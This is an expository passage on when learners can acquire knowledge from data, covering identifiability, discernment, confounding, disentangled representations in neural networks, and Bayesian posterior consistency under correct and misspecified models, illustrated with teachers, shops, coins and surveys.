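Whether a given set of beliefs satisfies K3 can also depend on how the distance between worlds is measured. Hössjer and colleagues offer straight-line distance for numbers, the count of differing entries for lists of yes-or-no facts, and an all-or-nothing distance for categories, but they leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

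If the pupil can add, the teacher passes under the all-or-nothing distance after the home test. But suppose she cares mainly about honesty, and so treats a pupil who guesses alone as closer to the true world than a pupil who gets help. As the ball around the true world widens, it then includes the guesser's world first. The ignorant person gives the true world and the guesser's world a total of 67 per cent, while the teacher now gives them only 53 per cent, so she fails K3. If she grouped pupils by their expected scores instead, the ball would include the helped pupil's world first, and she would pass with 93 per cent. Once she has the observer's report, she passes under all three distances.

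Hössjer and colleagues also consider replacing K3 with a single measure of how far a person's beliefs are from certainty of the truth. One candidate, the Wasserstein distance, is here the average distance between the true world and the worlds the person believes in. That average is 0.10 for the learner who is certain that the true world lies between 0.5 and 0.6 when it is 0.45, and 0.25 for the ignorant person. By this measure the learner has acquired knowledge, even though she has ruled out the true world. Another candidate, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends only on how strongly she believes in the true world, and by that measure she has not acquired knowledge.

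Either answer can be reasonable. An engineer who needs the number to within 0.2 is better off with this learner than with the ignorant person, but someone who will act only on the exact value is not. The allowed distance has to depend on how someone will use the belief, and anyone who claims that a learner has acquired knowledge should state that distance.

### Who can apply the definition

The teacher can't check K3 for herself, because she doesn't know which world to centre the ball on. Hössjer and colleagues leave that check to a supervisor who knows the truth. A reliabilist wouldn't object to this in principle. A thermometer can be accurate even if nobody has checked it, and a person can likewise have knowledge that nobody can confirm.

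Even without a supervisor, someone can assess the test before any pupil takes it by supposing each world true in turn and working out how often the test would move the teacher's beliefs the right way. Under the all-or-nothing distance, a ten-question home test does this for a pupil who can add or gets help if the pupil scores seven or more, which happens 88 per cent of the time. It does this for a guesser who scores six or fewer, which happens 83 per cent of the time. These percentages describe the method in general and don't show whether it worked for a particular pupil. They hold only if the success rates are right, at 0.5 per question for a guesser and 0.8 for the others.

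The teacher can also estimate her own chance of having acquired knowledge. After eight right answers, she has acquired it if the pupil can add or gets help. She gives those two worlds a combined probability of 93 per cent, so she can be 93 per cent confident that she has knowledge. But the teacher who rolled the die can reach the same figure by the same calculation.

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a problem for reliabilism, has the same circularity. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. One diagnosis is that her investigation could never have shown the gauge to be wrong, because she had no other source of information about the tank. To test the gauge,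 she would have to measure the fuel another way.

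## Checking whether the data can single out the true world

More readings would not have helped Roxanne, because a stuck gauge on an empty tank can show "full" just as steadily as a working gauge on a full one. A statistical model is identifiable if it contains no such pair of worlds:

$$\text{if } P(D \mid x) = P(D \mid x') \text{ for every possible } D, \text{ then } x = x'$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are worlds, and $D$ is any data the learner might see. The coin model is identifiable, because long runs of tosses have different probabilities when the chance of heads is 0.52 than when it is 0.53. The model of the take-home test is not identifiable, because each score is as likely under ability as under help.

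Anyone who has the model can check identifiability, even before collecting data, whereas checking K3 requires knowing the true world. But the identifiability check covers only the worlds in that model. If the teacher had never thought of helpers, her model would contain just the guesser and the able pupil, and it would be identifiable.

### Two shops and one total

Suppose an accountant wants to know the average weekly profits of two shops, $a$ and $b$, in thousands of pounds. She sees only their combined profit each week, which varies around $a+b$ with a variance of 1. Her priors for $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal distributions, so she expects each shop to break even, give or take about £1,000.

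A possible world is a pair of values for $a$ and $b$. The pairs (5, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2) all add up to 4, so they give any series of weekly totals the same probability. It helps to describe each world by its sum and difference instead. Under the accountant's priors, $a+b$ and $a-b$ are independent, and each has a variance of 2. The weekly totals depend only on the sum, so Bayes' rule revises her belief about the sum and leaves her belief about the difference as it was. After $n$ weeks, her remaining uncertainty about the first shop is

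$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid D) = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2}{2n+1} + 2\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets comes from the sum and shrinks towards zero, leaving only the constant 2 that comes from the difference. Her standard deviation for $a$ falls from 1 to 0.82 after one week and 0.72 after ten, but it stays above 0.70 however long she waits.

Let the true values of $a$ and $b$ be 5 and −1. With unlimited data, the accountant is certain that $a + b$ is 4. Her forecast for the next week has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, which matches the actual distribution of profits, so nobody who sees only the past totals could forecast better. She believes that $a$ is about 2, give or take 0.71, and her probability that $a$ is positive has risen from 0.5 to 0.998. Since $a$ is in fact positive, she has learned this almost fully. But she gives the same probability to "$b$ is positive", which is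 false because the second shop is losing £1,000 a week.

The owner now asks what would happen if he closed the second shop. Closing it sets $b$ to 0 and, we assume, leaves $a$ unchanged. The accountant expects the weekly profit to fall from 4 to 2, but it would rise to 5. Her answer is off by 3, and if the owner relies on it, he will keep the loss-making shop.

K3 does not detect the problem. A pair of values is close to the true pair only if its sum and difference are both close to the true ones. The accountant is now certain of the right sum, and her belief about the difference has not changed, so she gives every ball around the true pair more probability than her prior did. Relative to that prior, she passes K1, K2 and K3 for the proposition that $a$ is positive. Her beliefs are closer to the truth than before, but she cannot identify the true pair from totals alone, however many more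 she sees.

This example is extreme. Under her priors, the chance of a difference of at least 6 in either direction is about one in 45,000. If those priors describe shops in general, her usual error about the closure would be nearer £700 than £3,000. But collecting more totals will not reduce her error, and she cannot tell from them whether her priors suit these two shops. A colleague who thinks the first shop's profits are harder to guess, and gives $a$ a variance of 9, would divide the same total into 3.6 and 0.4. The two accountants would always make the same forecasts but would never agree about either shop.

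Even when a model isn't identifiable, the data can settle some questions. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) works out which ones in a linear case, as part of a theory of how language models learn a task from examples in a prompt. Each example gives a list of $d$ inputs and their weighted sum, but not the weights. The weights that fit all the examples form a set whose dimension is $d$ minus the number of independent examples. A new list has only one possible weighted sum if it is a linear combination of the lists already seen. The accountant has seen only the list (1, 1), one of each shop, so she can work out the profit from two of each, but not from (1, 0), the first shop alone. She could work that out too if she had the figures for enough weeks when only one shop was open.

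### What a learner's features can separate

Hössjer and colleagues use the word discernment for the finest division of the possible worlds into cells that a learner can make. Evidence can move belief from one cell to another, but within a cell the learner has to divide belief among the worlds in the same proportions as the ignorant person would. The teacher who sees only test scores has two cells, one for the guesser and one for both the able pupil and the helped pupil. Right answers move her belief into the second cell, but she still has to divide it equally between the two worlds there.

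If every possible set of data has the same probability in one world as in another, the two worlds always fall in the same cell, so a failure of identifiability limits discernment. Discernment can also be limited when the worlds are identifiable, because a learner can merge worlds that the data could have separated. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues describe a learner who tosses a coin many times but uses only the first decimal of the share of heads. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.52, she becomes certain that the first decimal is 5 and spreads her belief evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. Her belief that the second decimal is 2 stays at 10 per cent, where it began. The tosses could have revealed the second decimal, but she would need a hundred cells instead of ten to learn it.

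With a fair coin, this learner can get even the first decimal wrong. After many tosses, the share of heads is about as likely to be slightly below 0.5 as slightly above it. She becomes certain that the first decimal is 4 if the share is below 0.5 and 5 if it is above, so about half the time she will be certain of something false.

Díaz-Pachón and colleagues prove limits that hold whatever data the learner receives. She can never fully learn that a proposition is true if every cell contains some worlds in which it is false, or that it is false if every cell contains some worlds in which it is true. Full knowledge is impossible whenever the true world shares its cell with others. Each limit applies only if the worlds that prevent learning or knowledge have positive probability under the ignorant baseline.

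Test scores can therefore never make the teacher certain that the pupil can add, because each of her cells contains a world in which he can't. If the pupil guesses, she can become certain that he can't add, because the world in which he guesses is the only one in its cell. If he gets help, she can't become certain either way. She can fully learn whether he is expected to score well, because he is in every world in one cell and in no world in the other.

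The same limits can affect a scientific replication. In an example from Hössjer and colleagues, two laboratories measure how common a disease's symptoms are, and their company wants to know whether the figures agree within a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point, and the second laboratory, which has incomplete details of how the first ran its study, can only narrow its own figure to a range five points wide. Matching figures would cover at most two points of that range, one on either side of the first laboratory's figure. The company can therefore be no more than 40 per cent sure that the figures agree, even if both laboratories examine everyone in their regions and the true figures are identical.

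Another theorem gives the minimum number of features a learner needs. If each feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, $n$ features can sort the worlds into at most $2^n$ cells. To give each of $d$ worlds its own cell, she therefore needs at least $\log_2 d$ features, rounded up. For eight cities she needs at least three, and whether a city is northern, coastal or large would be enough if each city had a different combination of answers. With only two features, at least two cities share a cell. If the person she is looking for lives in one of them, a learner who starts with equal belief in each city can be at most 50 per cent sure of the right one.

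Díaz-Pachón and colleagues illustrate this with polls that ask people only whether they live in the north. Suppose four of the eight cities are northern and each poll reaches a random 1 per cent of the population. After 500 polls, the chance that they have all missed a particular person is below 1 per cent. If she truthfully answers "north", the pollster has fully learned that she lives there, but still gives her actual city a probability of only 25 per cent. More polls asking the same question would not raise this figure, but two more well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify her city. The number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of possible worlds, and twenty are enough for a million. Finding the right twenty is usually harder, and the theorem doesn't show how to do it.

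A learner with the finest possible discernment can also fail to reach full knowledge. In one of Díaz-Pachón and colleagues' examples, a learner considers all the beliefs whose average equals the observed share of heads and adopts the one closest to the ignorant person's. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time in the long run, her belief has the right average but never narrows, and she still gives a 25 per cent probability to the chance of heads being above 0.9. If the coin is fair, her belief is still spread evenly from 0 to 1 even after unlimited tosses, because its average was already 0.5. She can solve the problem by adding a second feature, the square of the chance of heads, which lets her adjust the spread of her belief as well as its average. A learner who applied Bayes' rule to the tosses would not have the problem, so the limit comes from how this learner forms her beliefs,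 not from the coin.

### Forecasts and causes

The accountant's forecasts were excellent until the owner proposed to change one of the quantities they relied on. People who infer causes from observations run the same risk. In a hypothetical survey, 40 per cent of people exercise and sleep well, 40 per cent do neither, 10 per cent only exercise and 10 per cent only sleep well. A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, could have an arrow from exercise to sleep or from sleep to exercise.

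In the first graph, half of all people exercise, and 80 per cent of them then sleep well, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't exercise. In the second, half of all people sleep well, and 80 per cent of them then have the energy to exercise, compared with 20 per cent of those who sleep badly. Both graphs fit the survey exactly.

| Per cent | Exercise affects sleep | Sleep affects exercise |
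|---|---|---|
| People who exercise and sleep well | 40 | 40 |
| Good sleepers among those who exercise | 80 | 80 |
| Good sleepers if everyone had to exercise | 80 | 50 |

Either graph works for guessing how well a stranger sleeps, but a government that plans to make everyone exercise needs to know which one is right. It can't find that out by surveying more people about the same two habits.

Observing a third variable can sometimes help. If exercise and a quiet bedroom were unrelated and each improved sleep, they would be uncorrelated in the whole population but generally correlated among good sleepers. If good sleep instead led people both to exercise and to look for quiet bedrooms, and nothing else linked the two, they would be correlated in the whole population but uncorrelated among good sleepers.

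Hössjer and colleagues discuss a related problem, unmeasured confounding, in their example of Adam and the symptoms of a mental disorder. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the supposed cause is night work, which actually has no effect on symptoms, and half the population has a family history of the disorder. Of those with the history, 80 per cent work nights and 30 per cent develop symptoms. Of those without it, 20 per cent work nights and 10 per cent develop symptoms.

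The risk is then 26 per cent among night workers and 14 per cent among everyone else, a ratio of 1.86. Someone who finds out Adam works nights should raise her forecast for him from the population's 20 per cent to 26 per cent. If he develops symptoms, she has learned something true, with active information of 0.38 bits. But she would be wrong to tell him a day job would protect him.

To calculate the causal risk, Hössjer and colleagues set the exposure to a chosen value for everyone and average over the confounders as they occur in the whole population. In this example, the risk is 20 per cent with or without night work, a ratio of 1. The calculation requires data on family history. Without them, the figures of 26 and 14 per cent would also fit a world in which night work causes the entire difference.

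### Hidden factors in neural networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers called a representation, from which it computes its output. Many researchers hoped that a network trained only on pictures would learn the separate factors that determine what the pictures show, such as an object's size and position. A representation that gives each factor its own number is called disentangled.

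The hope resembles that of independent component analysis, an older attempt to recover separate sources from mixtures of them. In a standard example, two microphones each record a mixture of two voices. If each microphone adds the voices in fixed proportions, and the voices don't follow normal distributions, a statistician can recover them up to their order and scale. The two shops show why normal distributions prevent this. Under the accountant's priors, $a+b$ and $a-b$, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, have the same joint distribution as $a$ and $b$, so a statistician can't tell from the distribution which pair is the original.

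If the mixing can be nonlinear, the sources generally can't be identified, whatever their distribution. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) attributes this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and proves a similar one for disentanglement. For any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every original one. For example, if one program draws pictures from size and position, another can draw the same pictures, equally often, from two mixtures of size and position. A network that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them, so its representation must be entangled with the factors of at least one program.

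Each mixed set can be converted back into the original, so the network has not lost information the way the accountant has. Someone who knew the conversion could read off size and position, but the pictures alone don't determine which conversion to use.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods did better in practice than the theorem implies. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven sets of pictures and 50 random starting points for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not tell which ones without labels that gave the true factors. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

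The theorem covers every conceivable way of generating pictures, but the real world may generate them in a more orderly way. Locatello and colleagues concluded that recovering the factors requires assumptions about both the network and the data, and that researchers should state them. Later work has looked for plausible assumptions that are strong enough.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every ideal training run produces the same one, apart from a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Two accountants with the same priors and the same unlimited totals would agree on everything and both be wrong about the shops, so agreement between runs is weak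 evidence that either run has found the truth.

Nelson and colleagues prove that different training runs learn nearly the same internal representation, up to rotations, reflections and shifts, if their final outputs agree and the later part of the network roughly preserves distances. Linear independent component analysis can then find a common set of axes. To show that the representation also matches the true hidden factors, they assume that the process that turns those factors into data roughly preserves distances too, and that the network can reconstruct its inputs perfectly. These assumptions rule out the severe distortions that the impossibility result relies on.

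The resulting method is to train an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and then apply independent component analysis to the compressed version. On synthetic benchmarks, this separated the known factors about as well as the best specialised methods. Nelson and colleagues used a larger autoencoder on microscope images of cells. There the method separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and the network then generalised better to new conditions.

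These results show that the assumptions can be good enough in practice. But in both tests, the researchers had outside information about what the method should find. In a new field, nobody could confirm from the data alone that the unknown process preserves distances. Nelson and colleagues criticize an earlier result for the same reason, saying that nobody can check its key condition without access to the true factors.

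### Similar predictions from different representations

Agreement between networks is fragile. Many classifiers and language models represent each input as a point and each possible answer as an arrow. The better an answer's arrow lines up with the point, the more probability the model gives that answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and one of them uses all the dimensions of its representation, their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the probabilities are only close.

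They proved that the representations can then be entirely different. They build a second model by rearranging the first model's clusters of points, together with the matching arrows, so that each answer has new neighbours. Lengthening all the arrows makes both models more confident in the same answers, while the points stay where they are. In a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of how well a linear transformation could map one representation onto the other stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match.

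Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in another, trained in the same way, they lay between cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear match between their representations was only 0.55. This pair shows that networks with similar scores can have different representations, but it does not test the theorem because their predictions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The networks also had only two dimensions in which to arrange the ten classes, far fewer than usual. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in wider networks.

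A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of measure matters. It compares models by their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their representations must be similar. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a much weaker guarantee, because it is barely affected by changes to answers to which both models assign very low probability, and those changes can rearrange the whole representation.

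The divergence does limit the distance between logits if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With ten classes, a minimum probability of one in a million and a divergence of 0.0001, the formula allows a squared distance of about 76,000. That is at least ten times the largest value possible for two such models, so the formula doesn't rule out any pair of them.

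This matters in practice for distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" network to copy the predictions of a larger "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained the usual way, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, could predict like the teacher but lose concepts that a simple linear test could detect in the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of these concepts. An engineer who has located a concept in the teacher therefore has to look for it again in the student, even if the two make nearly the same predictions.

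## Checking whether beliefs settle on the truth as data grow

More data can help a learner find which of two worlds is true only if the worlds predict different things. Her posterior is consistent at a world $x_0$ if, when $x_0$ is the true world, the probability she assigns to every ball around it tends to 1 as the data grow. Hössjer and colleagues treat consistency as the long-run version of full knowledge. It is a much stronger condition than K3, which any improvement on ignorance satisfies.

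Díaz-Pachón and colleagues give the usual conditions for beliefs to settle on the truth as data grow, a property called consistency. The data must identify the true world, the model must be correct, and the prior must put enough weight near the truth. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin, and starts with belief spread evenly over every possible chance of heads, meets all three conditions. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, trace the first consistency result to Laplace. They describe consistency as a frequentist check on Bayesian updating, because an oracle who knew the true value could confirm that the method gets close to it.

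### Doob's theorem and Schwartz's

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, in one sense, convergence requires very few conditions beyond identifiability. Suppose the true world is drawn at random from the learner's own prior and then produces independent observations. If the model is identifiable, her posterior is consistent with probability 1. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof.

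The proof first shows that complete data would identify the true world. An endless series of observations reveals how often every kind of result occurs, and in an identifiable model only one world has those frequencies. The proof then shows that the learner's beliefs converge to the truth as data grow. Her belief at each stage is her best forecast of what she will believe later. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge. Here it converges to what she would believe given all the data, which is the truth.

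Doob's theorem is weak because its "probability 1" comes from the learner's prior. The theorem applies to a learner who is sure that a coin favours tails and spreads her belief over chances of heads from 0 to 0.5. But if the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, her belief will gather just below 0.5 and stay there. The theorem allows this because her prior gave 0.7 no probability. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, points out that Doob's result is completely satisfactory if the parameter really is drawn at random from a known distribution. If the parameter is fixed and unknown, and the prior was chosen for convenience, the statistician needs to know at which parameter values her method fails.

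Miller argues in defence that a sensible prior makes the exceptions very rare. If a model has finitely many parameters and the prior gives some density to every value, the exceptions have a total length, area or volume of zero. He concedes that this doesn't show whether any particular value is among them.

In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that ensures beliefs settle on the truth as data grow. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a world from the true one, which is the average number of bits per observation by which the true world predicts the data better. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.52, a world where the chance is 0.6 has a divergence of 0.0189 bits, and one where it is 0.53 has a divergence of only 0.0003 bits. After a thousand tosses, the data will typically be about half a million times less probable under 0.6 than under 0.52, but only 1.2 times less probable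 under 0.53.

Now let $A$ be a set of wrong worlds and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ the observations. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid D) = \frac{\int_A \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_x(Z_i)}{p_{x_0}(Z_i)}\,dP_0(x)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_x(Z_i)}{p_{x_0}(Z_i)}\,dP_0(x)}$$

where $p_x(Z_i)$ is the probability of an observation in world $x$. The top line shrinks exponentially if some statistical test can reliably tell the true world from all those in $A$. The bottom line shrinks more slowly than any exponential if the prior gives some weight to the worlds within every divergence of the truth, however small. When both conditions hold, belief in $A$ therefore falls to zero, and it does so for every true world that meets them.

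Schwartz's condition on the prior is sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) gives an example in which measurements always fall within an interval of length 1 at an unknown position. Moving the interval even slightly makes some of the measurements impossible, so the divergence from the true position to any other is infinite. No prior can meet the condition, yet the posterior still converges to the true position.

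Schwartz's theorem also concerns the distribution of the data, so extending its result to the parameters requires a separate argument. The consistency proof in *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) needs this extra step. The step isn't always possible. The accountant, for example, becomes certain of the total profit but never of either shop's profit.

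### Priors that lead away from the truth

These exceptions matter little for coins, but they can be serious when the unknown is a curve or distribution that no finite list of numbers describes. In 1963 Freedman published a simple example, with whole numbers as data, in which the posterior is inconsistent. He later showed that the consistent pairs of truth and prior form a small set in a topological sense. This doesn't contradict Doob, because a topologically small set can still have a prior probability of 1. According to Kleijn, many statisticians concluded that Bayesian methods could not meet frequentist standards in such problems. He argues that Freedman's result shows only that the prior must satisfy a further condition, and Schwartz had already found one.

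Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, show that a prior need not be perverse to fail. Their counterexamples involve an everyday task, estimating the centre of a set of measurements. They also warn that the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for an unknown distribution, can mislead a statistician who uses it too aggressively.

Suppose she knows only that the errors are symmetric about the true centre, and builds a Dirichlet prior for them around the Cauchy curve, a bell shape with heavy tails. This prior allows for errors of every shape. But when no two measurements coincide, her belief about the centre behaves much as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve.

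Suppose the true centre is 0 and the errors cluster tightly around −2 and 2, in equal numbers. The Cauchy curve then fits best with its centre near 1.73 or −1.73. As the measurements accumulate, the learner becomes nearly certain of one of these wrong centres, and can switch between them. Schwartz's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a Dirichlet prior puts all its weight on distributions made up of separate points, and any smooth distribution has infinite divergence from these.

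A prior that seems to build in less knowledge isn't necessarily safer. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) consider people who each have a long list of yes-or-no characteristics, and an outcome that depends on those characteristics in an unknown way. The prior is a mixture of simpler priors, under each of which only the first few characteristics matter. The posterior is consistent whatever the true relationship is if these simpler priors are normal distributions, but it is usually inconsistent if they are flat.

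### How fast belief narrows

For well-behaved models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior after many observations. It is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the world that makes the data most probable. Hössjer and colleagues combine this with the standard result on how far that estimate strays from the truth. If $X_k$ is a world drawn at random from the learner's beliefs after $k$ independent observations, then

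$$\sqrt{k}\,(X_k - x_0) \to N\!\left(0,\; 2J(x_0)^{-1}\right)$$

where $J(x_0)$, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation shows about the parameter. The 2 is there because two errors of the same size add up, the spread of belief around the estimate and the estimate's own distance from the truth.

The distance therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. For a coin with a 0.52 chance of heads, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.05 after a hundred tosses, 0.005 after ten thousand and 0.0005 after a million. Telling this coin from a fair one usually takes thousands of tosses, even though a learner can be confident after one thousand that it is nearly fair.

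Hössjer and colleagues state that someone who keeps tossing the coin in this example will, with probability 1, fully learn whether it is fair to within a chosen margin. A small exception arises if the margin is 0.05 and the chance of heads is exactly 0.55, so that the coin just counts as fair. The tosser's posterior concentrates at 0.55, but the share of it below 0.55 keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1, averaging about one half. She therefore finds the true chance of heads but never settles whether the coin is fair to within the margin.

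### Forecasts that merge with the truth

Forecasts can converge on the truth under weaker conditions than beliefs about worlds require. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a learner's forecasts merge with the truth if every event to which she gives probability zero has a true probability of zero. This means that, with probability 1, the largest difference between her forecasts and the true probabilities across all future events shrinks to zero.

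The condition holds whenever a learner gives the true world a probability above zero. The teacher of the take-home test meets it by giving each of her three worlds a probability of one third. If the pupil can add, her forecasts for all his future home tests approach the true probabilities, but her belief that he can add never rises above 50 per cent.

Diaconis and Freedman have an artificial example in which forecasts merge with the truth even though the posterior is inconsistent at one parameter value.

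The tosser with the uniform prior does not meet the Blackwell–Dubins condition. She gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.52, and this event is certain if 0.52 is the true chance. Her forecasts for the next toss, or the next thousand, still converge to the true probabilities, but her probability for that event stays at zero however many tosses she sees.

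Two of the teacher's worlds imply the true chance of a right answer to each question, 80 per cent, and together they start with two thirds of her belief. She therefore gives any sequence of answers at least two thirds of its true probability. Over any number of questions, her total log loss can exceed that of someone who knows the true chance by at most $\log_2 1.5$, or about 0.58 bits.

Ray Solomonoff applied the same idea to every process that a computer could simulate. His ideal learner starts with a prior over all of them that favours short programs. If $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process $\mu$, that process starts with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. For a sequence of zeros and ones, it follows that

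$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $M_t$ is the learner's probability that the next digit is a one and $\mu_t$ is the true probability. If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the total squared error over all time averages at most about 35. The learner can expect to be off by more than 0.1 on no more than about 3,500 occasions, even in an endless sequence.

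This is a strong guarantee for so general a learner, but no computer can carry out the full calculation. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and the bound doesn't show when the errors will end. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the learner will identify the right program. Suppose one program of 100 bits and another of 110 give the same probabilities for every sequence. The learner will always favour the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1, whichever of them resembles the process that produces the data.

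### When perfect prediction yields a program

A learner can conclude more from successful prediction if the sequence follows a fixed rule with no randomness. E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit in the 1960s. A learner sees more and more of a sequence and proposes a program for it at each stage. She identifies the sequence if, after finitely many changes of mind, she settles on one program that generates all of it.

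Suppose a computer program predicts each term of a sequence from the earlier ones, always gives an answer and makes only finitely many mistakes. An observer can use it to build a generator for the whole sequence. The generator starts with the actual terms up to and including the last one the program got wrong, then repeatedly runs the program and adds each prediction to the list. If the program makes another mistake, the observer rebuilds the generator with the longer list of actual terms. After the last mistake, the generator reproduces every term and she never has to change it.

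John Case and Carl Smith studied such cases systematically in 1983, including predictors that sometimes run for ever without answering. With such predictors, the observer can't always tell where the last mistake was. She may keep changing programs for ever, although all but finitely many of them will be correct. Case and Smith called this behaviourally correct identification.

In either case, she cannot know whether she has made her last mistake. No single computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, because for any such predictor another program can generate a sequence that does the opposite of each prediction. Even a program that matches the output may not describe what produces it. For example, the same two-line program matches a lamp that is on and off in alternate seconds, whether a timer or a child at the switch controls it.

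### The coin that alternates

Most learners have to work with models that leave something out. A model is misspecified when the true world is not among those it allows. In 1966 Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the allowed world or worlds with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart later worked out how fast this happens and what shape the posterior takes.

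Suppose a machine lays a coin down heads, tails, heads, tails, without fail. An observer who takes these for independent tosses of a coin with an unknown chance of heads has no world in her model for strict alternation. For a fixed chance of heads $x$, her average loss per toss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 x - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-x)$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals one bit. Her posterior depends only on the number of heads. After 1,000 tosses it is centred on one half with a standard deviation of 0.016, exactly as if she had tossed a fair coin and seen 500 heads.

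She now considers the proposition that between 450 and 550 of the next 1,000 tosses will be heads. Before the first toss she gave it a probability of 10 per cent, and now she gives it 97.6 per cent. The proposition is true, since exactly 500 will be heads. She has gained 3.27 bits of active information out of a possible 3.31, and more tosses will bring her closer to full learning.

But she predicts the next toss no better than a guesser. She gives heads and tails almost exactly equal chances, so she loses one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 tosses, while someone who knew the rule would lose nothing. She also thinks two successive tosses are as likely to match as to differ, although they never match.

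More tosses can't help because her model ignores their order. A slightly larger model would take account of it. In that model, the first toss is even and each later toss differs from the one before with an unknown chance, which has a uniform prior. A learner using this model loses about 11 bits over the first 1,000 tosses, and after them she gives the correct side a probability of 99.9 per cent every time. The first observer could also discover her mistake by testing the model itself. If the tosses were independent and the coin fair, perfect alternation for 1,000 tosses would have a chance of one in $2^{999}$.

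The alternating coin also shows that misspecification can make a learner misjudge her own uncertainty. Her standard deviation of 0.016 would be correct for the share of heads in 1,000 independent tosses, but the machine would produce exactly 500 heads every time. If the coin instead repeated its last result 90 per cent of the time, the share of heads would vary about three times as much between runs of 1,000 tosses as her model implies. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2012 that such mismatches can persist however much data she collects.

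If two allowed worlds are equally close to the truth, belief may not settle at all. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner thinks its chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6 and starts with equal belief in each. Every head multiplies her odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 93 per cent chance that she is more than 98 per cent sure of one of these wrong values. If she keeps tossing forever, she will switch between them infinitely often.

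### Limits of the data and limits of the rule

The observer of the alternating coin fails because of her model. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues' feature-matching learner, who adopts the belief closest to ignorance that has the right average, fails on ordinary independent tosses, which an ordinary Bayesian can learn from. Starting from a uniform prior, the learner's density over the coin's chance of heads is

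$$P(x) = \frac{\lambda e^{\lambda x}}{e^{\lambda} - 1}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to make the average of $x$ equal the observed share of heads. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution. When the share is one half, $\lambda$ is zero, which is why even endless tosses of a fair coin leave this learner's belief flat.

Díaz-Pachón and colleagues prove a theorem about which propositions this learner can come close to learning fully. For a single coin, these are the true propositions whose truth sets are intervals that reach 0 or 1, such as "the chance of heads is at least 0.6". This overstates what the learner can learn in practice, because the theorem lets $\lambda$ take any value, while the tosses fix it. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.7, even endless tosses raise the learner's belief that the chance is at least 0.6 only from 40 to 71 per cent.

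They motivate such limits partly by the data processing inequality, the theorem that summarising data can never add information and may lose some. In this case, the share of heads and the number of tosses together keep all the information that independent tosses provide about the chance of heads. The feature-matching learner ignores the number of tosses, so it treats a share of one half the same way after two tosses as after two billion.

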